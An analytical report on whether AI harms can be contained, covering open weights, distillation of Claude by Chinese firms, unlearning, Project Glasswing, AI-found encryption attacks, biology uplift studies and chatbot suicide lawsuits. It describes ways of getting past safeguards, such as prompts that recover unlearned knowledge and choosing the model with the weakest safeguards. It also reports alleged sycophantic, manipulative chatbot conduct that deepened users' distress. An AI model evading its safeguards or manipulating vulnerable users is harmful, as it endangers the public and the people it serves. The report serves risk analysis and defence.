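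A hosted trial may not reveal what the model can do without its safeguards, so the developer also has to fine-tune the model or let trusted testers do so. The developer should be careful about sending those testers the weights, since Meta's experience with LLaMA shows that one person can make restricted weights public.

Companies that rent out computing power still have some control over the largest models after publication. K3.1 Pro is about seven times the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which already needs about $200,000 worth of chips. Most people will therefore use it through a hosting company, which can check customers' identities, watch for abuse and refuse dangerous requests. A rule requiring these safeguards would affect many ordinary misusers but not governments or rich criminal groups with their own machines, and it would become less effective each year as hardware became cheaper.

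Governments can also restrict exports. Baptista reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software, and proposed restrictions on AI tools that find software flaws. Such rules could discourage a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model, depending on how officials apply them, but they could not retrieve a model that people in other countries had already downloaded.

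Provenance tools help trace where a model came from. Researchers can sometimes work out which model an altered version descends from, or put a hidden mark in the weights that survives some modifications. A hosting site could use these methods to find renamed copies of a model it had taken down, and investigators could use them to connect an attack to a particular model. Someone with enough skill can defeat both methods, and neither can delete a private copy.

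The last possibility is that old models become obsolete. Most users move to better ones, and an old model may lose much of its value for hacking as defenders repair the flaws it can find. That puts some limit on L, the time that the leftover harm lasts, though many organisations run outdated software for years. Obsolescence helps much less in biology, because a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus today will be able to give the same help in ten years, and people will be no less vulnerable unless governments have improved their defences.

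Old weights become cheaper to run over time. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, computing power that costs $200,000 today will cost $50,000 in four years and $12,500 in eight. A newer open-weight model may make an old one irrelevant, but often by offering the same dangerous help and more.

### The benefits of permanence

Supporters of open weights see permanence as an advantage as well as a danger. When a scientist publishes a result from an open model, others should be able to repeat it on the same weights. With a hosted model, the developer may have changed or retired the version by the time anyone tries. Researchers who study a model's internal workings usually need the weights, and they can build on one another's findings for years if the model stays available.

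Because published weights cannot be recalled, users can also keep running a model whatever its provider later does. Fable 5's customers lost the model for more than two weeks because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working. A hospital can test one version thoroughly, run it without sending patient data elsewhere, and keep it unchanged for as long as it likes. If people adapt an open-weight model to a language that large companies neglect, no company can make their work useless by retiring the model. Security teams can use open-weight models on confidential systems, and no provider can cut them off during an attack.

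These benefits are substantial, and they easily justify publishing a model with no dangerous abilities. But most of them do not require a developer to publish its most capable model immediately. Last year's model may be good enough for the hospital, and the scientist needs an unchanging model more than a top-ranked one. A developer could also wait to publish a model until it retires the hosted version, when people can often already download something equally capable.

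Deciding whether to publish the weights of a model like GPT-4o would be difficult. If OpenAI had published them in February 2026, the users who mourned the model could have kept the exact version they were attached to, but OpenAI could no longer have changed how the model responded to users it was harming.

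## Whether copied capabilities can be taken back from rivals

Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect its abilities, because competitors can copy some of them through distillation.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to program as well as a competitor's closed model. It collects prompts, such as several thousand programming problems, sends them to the closed model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then filters the answers, for instance by running each program and discarding those that fail. Finally, it fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the problems and the remaining answers. Each training step adjusts the student's weights slightly to make the teacher's answer more likely. By the end, the student can also solve many problems that were not in the collection.

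In a small-scale example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 model to train a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They selected about 5,000 answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained on the resulting 10,750 examples. The case appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

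A teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write new tasks for it to practise on. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable, because the student can imitate the steps as well as the result.

If the teacher's developer closes the company's account, the company gets no new answers. But it still has the old ones on its own machines and can use them again to train its next model. The student runs without the teacher, so in the formula for total harm, closing the account leaves q close to 1 for any harm the student causes.

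Detecting distillation early limits how many of a model's answers a competitor can collect, but it doesn't recover the answers already taken. Anthropic discovered one campaign early, before the Chinese developer MiniMax had released the model it was training on Claude's answers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

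### The campaigns of 2026

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and an answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

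Anthropic then wrote to two US senators, alleging that operators linked to Alibaba had used fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It put Alibaba's exchanges between May and July at more than 151 million. That period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two counts can't be added. Anthropic gave totals for five of the seven companies, over periods of very different lengths.

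| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is only about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average was more than three times as high.

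Some developers got Claude's answers to requests that other people had written. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors of people using Claude through other companies' services. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers to them as coming from its Kimi model. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, one customer's requests contained working login details for several large Chinese companies. Banning Moonshot's accounts would not make those details secret again.

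On September 8, the US intelligence agency NSA published an advisory on distillation jointly with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and another Chinese developer, StepFun. The agencies alleged that Chinese companies had been targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reported that the agencies described distillation as "the core" of these companies' development strategy. They also stressed that the technique itself is legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

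EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". Alibaba did not immediately comment on Anthropic's September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At a meeting in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They told US officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

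Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in this dispute. Its counts also come from its own account records. But Chinese researchers have published papers on training models with American models' answers, so there is little doubt that the practice is common. The exact numbers are much less certain, and so is how much of the copying was ordered by company leaders.

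### How much ability a student acquires

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much of a teacher model's skill a student model gains from different kinds of access to the teacher. They made the teacher by fine-tuning a small open-weight model, which raised its score on a set of school maths problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. The student was a fresh copy of the original model, so it started 40.6 percentage points behind the teacher.

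A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Some developers let programmers see the probabilities of the few likeliest tokens. When the researchers trained the student on these restricted scores, it solved 8.8% of the problems, recovering about 12% of the skill. With the scores for every token, it recovered 56%. They then trained a student on 2,000 worked solutions that the teacher had written, and it solved 43.0% of the problems:

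(43.0 − 4.0) / (44.6 − 4.0) ≈ 0.96

The researchers repeated the test with a programming skill.

| What the student was trained on | Share of maths skill recovered | Share of programming skill recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restricted scores | 12% | 46% |
| Full scores | 56% | 44% |
| The teacher's written answers | 96% | 100% |

Hiding the scores therefore gives little protection as long as the model still writes answers, and customers pay for the answers.

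The experiment shows that a few thousand answers can be enough to copy one narrow skill, which matters for safety because some dangerous skills are narrow too. It does not show that a competitor can copy 96% of what Claude can do. The teacher and student both had 0.6 billion parameters and differed only in the teacher's fine-tuning, so the student was certainly large enough to learn the skill. Nie and colleagues regard the result as something like an upper limit, and do not settle how well skills transfer between models of different sizes or families.

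*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation explains only part of Chinese developers' progress. It responded to Anthropic's February figures. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. The newsletter compares this substantial amount with the 20 billion tokens in the fine-tuning dataset of Olmo 3, an open model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, however, would have made almost no difference.

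Copying a model also takes more than collecting its answers. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The best models now also depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The student has to make those attempts itself, so a developer cannot replace them with Claude's answers and needs a lot of its own computing power.

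These points are still sound, but the article's estimate of the scale is out of date. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

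Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but did not, partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It did release GLM-5.4 that month, which it built on an existing model. This suggests that distillation speeds up developers who could also make progress without it, though one delayed model is weak evidence.

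On that view, distillation mostly saves a competitor time. The added harm is mostly what happens before the competitor would have developed the capability itself, as it is when a developer publishes a model shortly before a rival releases an equivalent.

### Whether safeguards transfer with the abilities

In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards. By September, it said outright that the safeguards do not transfer. It published no measurements with either statement.

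The classifiers that screen requests to Claude and the systems that detect abusive accounts are separate from the model, so a student model trained on Claude's answers cannot pick them up. Refusals are answers, so a student trained on enough of them would probably learn to refuse as well. But a company that wants programming skill will have few refusals in its data and good reason to delete them. Whether its model refuses dangerous requests then depends mainly on the safeguards the company adds itself.

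White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in an April memo that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately remove safeguards. He also acknowledged that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Anthropic also reports that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. Anthropic does not say how large the effect is. If the effect is large, a developer cannot keep a dangerous skill from being copied just by having its model refuse to discuss the subject.

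Refusing still makes copying harder. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI tried to collect answers about hacking from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards spoiled these attempts and that Z.AI gave up. Z.AI's staff then turned to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards, and used an older Claude model mostly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 later turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, although distillation may have contributed only a little to that ability. When several closed models have similar skills, a competitor can choose the one with the weakest safeguards, so one company's caution does little to protect the other companies' customers.

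### What each remedy can still change

Limits on access mainly affect answers that a competitor has not yet collected. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so it can ban them together, and it asks some users to verify their identity. Bans alone did not stop Alibaba, which quickly moved its requests to a second group of accounts after Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000.

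Newer measures seem to work better. In October Anthropic reported early results suggesting that distillers could now collect 90% to 99% less data, while blocking harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to EconoTimes. But the same reduction would still have left Alibaba with between 1.5 and 15 million of its 151 million exchanges. Even the lower number is ten times what DeepSeek had collected by February, and hundreds of times the 2,000 solutions that were enough to copy a maths skill.

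Competitors that lose access to one company's models can also distill another's. Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). According to Interconnects, nobody is likely to be able to fully prevent distillation while companies let programmers use their best models.

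One of Anthropic's measures affects some material that distillers have already saved. Programmers who use Claude receive its detailed reasoning only in encrypted form, and several of the newest models can read that reasoning back only for the account that produced it or a linked account. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that if the company bans the account, a distiller will find it harder to use the saved reasoning from a new account. The measure doesn't affect ordinary answers or reasoning that someone has already extracted.

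A developer can also alter the answers so that a student model learns less from them. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of doing this with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student and 10,000 prompts, then scored the student on maths, programming and conversation. Rewording the answers made almost no difference. Replacing 30% of them with wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but hardly affected its maths or programming, and no paying customer would accept that many errors. Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, cutting the student's maths score from 67.8% to 31.4% without hurting its programming.

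Jiang's hypothetical attacker trained on every answer exactly as it arrived. A cleverer attacker would do at least as well, so the defences that failed here would fail against that attacker too. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed how much this assumption matters by examining a defence that changes a teacher's choice of words to mislead students. Cleaning up the collected answers before training made the student significantly more accurate, without further requests to the teacher. A developer that relies on such a defence therefore needs to say what kind of attacker it was tested against.

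A developer can watermark a model's answers by hiding a statistical pattern in them, and later look for signs of the pattern in a rival model suspected of training on those answers. If the pattern survives training, it can help show where the rival model's abilities came from, even years after the copying. But the developer has to add the watermark before anyone collects the answers, and finding it does not make the rival model any less capable. Watermarks are mainly useful as evidence for a lawsuit or sanctions.

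Governments can make it harder for a company to train a student model on answers it already has by restricting its access to computing power. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' sources expect it could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Such delays give defenders more time to prepare, but they also slow work that has nothing to do with distillation. The rule has less effect on models that already exist, because running a student model takes far less computing power than training one.

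Other penalties look weaker. Lawfare doubted that the US government's April plan would deter Chinese developers. Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but a company would still have to show that a competitor had broken a contract or stolen intellectual property. A court could perhaps order the competitor to delete the student model, but an American court would struggle to enforce that order in China. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI also publish the weights of many of their models, and a company that obeyed the order could not delete copies others had downloaded.

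## Whether disclosed dangerous information can be contained

A company that distils a closed model keeps the model's answers on its own machines. A person who gets a dangerous answer from a model can write it down or remember it, and changing the model later does not erase the notes or the memory.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, since merely learning that something is possible can encourage others to try it. Even public information can become more dangerous when someone draws attention to it. A person who wants to do harm has many methods to consider, and pointing out the most effective ones saves them much of the search.

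If 40 people get dangerous instructions from a closed model before its developer retrains it, the model will refuse later requests, but those 40 people can still use what they learned and tell others.

### What unlearning removes from a model

Unlearning is meant to erase a subject from a model, but even if it worked perfectly, it would change only the model's future answers. In practice it often hides the knowledge instead of removing it, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, found that a cleverly worded prompt can also bring it back.

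Some unlearning methods hold up better than others, though which ones depends on the test. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tried simple changes to the prompt. RMU and TAR held up well, but with ELM, putting irrelevant Hindi text before the question recovered 57.3% accuracy.

*Representational Inertia* (2026) used a more invasive test. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers copied the original model's internal activity at one layer into the unlearned model, then let the remaining layers run. With RMU, accuracy on the forbidden subject jumped back to the original level when they copied the activity at the sixth layer. With ELM, it recovered only gradually, once they bypassed nearly all the layers that unlearning had changed. ELM was the weaker method in one test and the stronger in the other, so a developer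 that tries only one kind of attack could easily choose the wrong method.

The copied activity might have carried the knowledge with it, so this test alone doesn't prove that the unlearned model had kept any. The researchers therefore tried to recover the knowledge using only the unlearned model. They got part of it back, which means the model had kept some.

Newer unlearning methods resist retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes one such method, but tests it only against retraining and warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety.

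Unlearning can help expose the information it was meant to remove. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes attacks that reconstruct deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. If a developer publishes weights and later replaces them with an unlearned version, anyone who kept both can compare them to look for what the developer removed. Filtering the training data avoids this problem if the developer never publishes an unfiltered version.

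### Information that loses its value

Even when nobody can take information back, it may be possible to make it useless. An attacker who knows about a flaw in a web server can exploit only the servers that still have it. If half of the remaining vulnerable servers install the fix each month, fewer than 2% are still vulnerable after six months. Repairing the servers reduces L in the formula for total harm.

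Knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon may stay dangerous for decades. Vaccines and treatments take years to develop and distribute, and a vaccine against one disease may do nothing against another.

Software flaws are therefore the more hopeful case, provided that defenders learn about them first. By convention, someone who finds a flaw reports it to the software's maintainers and waits 90 days before publishing it. If a fix comes out sooner, the finder usually waits about 45 days after its release so that users have time to install it.

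### Mythos Preview and the backlog of repairs

Anthropic applied this idea to a whole model in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to about 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or maintain critical software, in a program called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake, the pseudonymous maintainer of another program, estimates that this took more than 100 developers about two months.

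Anthropic also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. The company publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
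| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a fix tripled. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, far more than had been reported. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those.

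VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), using the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's count of 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic's report, so the higher figure better measures what maintainers repaired. Neither figure includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products, and Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed VulnCheck's total.

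VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws were very dangerous, since attackers had used only 2 of the 442 it had tracked. This is a fair challenge to the more dramatic descriptions of Mythos Preview, but attackers would also have used few of the flaws if the secrecy had worked.

The slow part of fixing security flaws is the human work. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. Pancake, who maintains another program alone as a hobby, received 372 reports in one email and found no false alarms. That program has a policy of fixing and publishing any known flaw within 24 hours, so accurate reports can overwhelm a volunteer as easily as bad ones. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic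 in May to slow down. In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

Attackers can also use a fix to work out where the flaw is, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn other public clues into attacks as well, so open-source projects have to release fixes faster. Anthropic's figure of 629 counts fixes that maintainers have released, but many users may not have installed them.

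Anthropic keeps the details of unrepaired flaws secret. For each flaw, it publishes only a hash, a string of characters computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches. This keeps Anthropic's description secret until then, but someone else could still find the same flaw.

That became easier on November 4, two days after Anthropic's latest count, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its hacking skills are comparable to those of Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. The restricted release had given defenders almost seven months, and they had repaired a lot of important software, but more than 4,000 reported flaws in open-source projects still had no known fix.

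### Encrypted data that adversaries already hold

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker's computer to solve. Large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, could solve some of the problems behind today's encryption. Governments and companies are therefore moving to "post-quantum" methods, many of which rely on problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 2026, AI models found new results about these replacements and separate results about the systems now in use.

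The results about the replacements are public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The attack did not affect any system in use. On November 30, the company published a more general attack on some lattice problems, two weeks after showing it to outside experts.

This attack requires a quantum computer. Against the current US standards, it would need vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are themselves far out of reach, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. The attack matters because it shows that making these systems larger adds less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed. CIRG expects researchers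 to improve the attack. It advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, but to build systems in which they can quickly replace any one method. The US standards agency NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

Publishing these results seems right. Nobody can use the attack today, and cryptographers can now test it and prepare alternatives.

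The discoveries that affect systems in use are still secret. On December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had privately reported findings that affect some current encryption but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery, separate from the lattice results, but would not say which methods it affected (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

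Officials could hardly tell people what to replace without hinting at the secret attack. The NSA published a list of methods to find and remove. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the list with the agency's earlier advice and concluded that one widely used family of methods was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought (Valsorda 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). The NSA didn't say this in its guidance, and Valsorda may be wrong, but anyone looking for the attack now has a good idea where to start.

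Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to hide an idea can alert an adversary to its value. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the official silence has also caused panic, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, which it could do without publishing the attack itself. Secrecy probably gains some time, but perhaps not much, since other companies with similar models may make the same discovery.

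Upgrading encryption protects only data sent afterward, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's records over the internet in 2026 and upgrades its encryption in 2028. An adversary who recorded the 2026 traffic and learns to break the old encryption in 2031 can still read those records. If they stay sensitive for 40 years, the patient is exposed for the remaining 35.

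Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are easier to repair than encryption. An adversary who learns to forge them in 2031 cannot use a forgery to interfere with a connection that ended in 2026. Once every system has stopped accepting the old signatures, the forgeries are mostly useless. This is a good reason to upgrade encryption first. A presidential order from June 2026 requires the US government's most important systems to upgrade how they agree on encryption keys by 2030 and their signatures by 2031.

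The harm from exposed data can sometimes be repaired by replacing the data. A bank can issue a new card number and a user can change a password, but a patient cannot change a past diagnosis.

### Whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Two controlled studies published in February 2026 tested how much AI adds to what beginners can do with the internet alone. Their results differed greatly, mainly because one study took place in a laboratory and the other on computers.

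*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading AI models with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

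Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference was just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

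The researchers chose the trial's main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. But so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a novice could have set up the work independently.

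In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer-based problems related to biological security. Ten had backgrounds outside science and engineering and alternated between using AI and not using it. The other 47 could program, and each worked either with AI or without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6.9. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better than they were.

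Nearly 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so people who were better at using AI might have gained more. But the study involved no laboratory work, and some participants already had experience testing or prompting language models.

Together, the studies suggest that in mid-2025 AI helped beginners much more with knowing what to do than with doing it. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to handle equipment. Neither study establishes how much the far more capable models of late 2026 would help. Hong and colleagues say that their result is not an estimate of the worst case.

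### When the information is already public

Many people argue that an AI model's dangerous answers mostly repeat what is already in textbooks and papers, so the model adds little risk and there is little left to contain. They are right about isolated facts, since making a model refuse to repeat a sentence from a standard textbook frustrates students and protects nobody.

But the comparison group in both studies had internet access, so the studies measured what AI adds to public information. It added a great deal on computer-based problems. Unlike a library, the models could select the relevant material, explain it and respond to a novice's particular mistake.

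AI could make a project much more likely to succeed even if every fact involved is already public. If a project has ten steps and a novice using public sources has a 50% chance of getting each one right, the chance of completing all ten is about 0.1%. If AI raises the chance for each step to 70%, the chance of completing the project rises to 2.8%, nearly thirty times as high. If AI helps with only three steps, because the other seven depend on manual skill, the chance rises less than threefold.

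The laboratory trial is closer to the second case. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made participants about 1.3 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, an effect no larger than the one for a single typical task. Both estimates are very uncertain. The objection was therefore fairly strong for laboratory work in 2025, but it weakens as models improve at working out why an experiment failed.

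Troubleshooting is also the part of a model's help that a developer can still take away. A novice can use saved instructions indefinitely, but has to ask again whenever a new problem comes up. The developer of a closed model can end that help by cutting off the novice's access, whereas a novice with an open-weight model can keep asking.

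## Deaths and psychological injuries linked to chatbots

The developer of a closed model can stop it from giving harmful answers, but cannot undo a death. Psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, may end with treatment but can leave lasting damage, while distress after a bad conversation may pass within days. Since 2024, families in several countries have sued chatbot companies in American courts over suicides, killings and mental illness. Most public information about the individual cases comes from the parties to the lawsuits, so much of it is still allegation.

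### The Garcia and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. He had been using Character.AI, a companion chatbot. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the chatbot had pushed her son to kill himself.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred such claims (Bloomberg Law, *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). In May 2025 the judge instead treated the chatbot as a product (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). The defendants settled with Garcia in January 2026 and also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court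 dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No jury had considered whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given their son information about suicide methods and had "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, also describes allegations that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family about his thoughts and kept the conversation going even as self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold.

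OpenAI answered that the full chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

Much of what each side says could be true. The same chat history could contain 100 referrals to a crisis line and months of conversation that made his distress worse. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death, but a badly designed chatbot is also most likely to harm people who have such thoughts. The flags could have increased because the conversations deepened his distress, or because he was describing distress that was growing for other reasons.

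### Later suits

In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the lawyers claimed OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The next month, a Connecticut woman's estate brought the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide, after her son killed her and then himself. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

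A California court decided in February 2026 to handle twelve of the cases together. By December there were 33, including the Raines', according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. The families would have to prove causation either way, but if ChatGPT is a product, they can win by proving that a defect in its design caused the injury, without also proving that OpenAI was careless.

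The rising number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how fast injuries are increasing. Many law firms now advertise for clients with such claims, according to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank.

Some newer suits concern injuries that people survived. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) describe both as recovering, but with "significant scars that may never heal". Carroll (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* that a man with bipolar disorder is suing over his suicide attempt, which he says happened because the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

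Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, victims' families sued OpenAI for failing to report the shooter. They allege that the company had already flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no legal duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence looks weaker where the company had flagged the account, though a flag does not prove that the user will carry out an attack.

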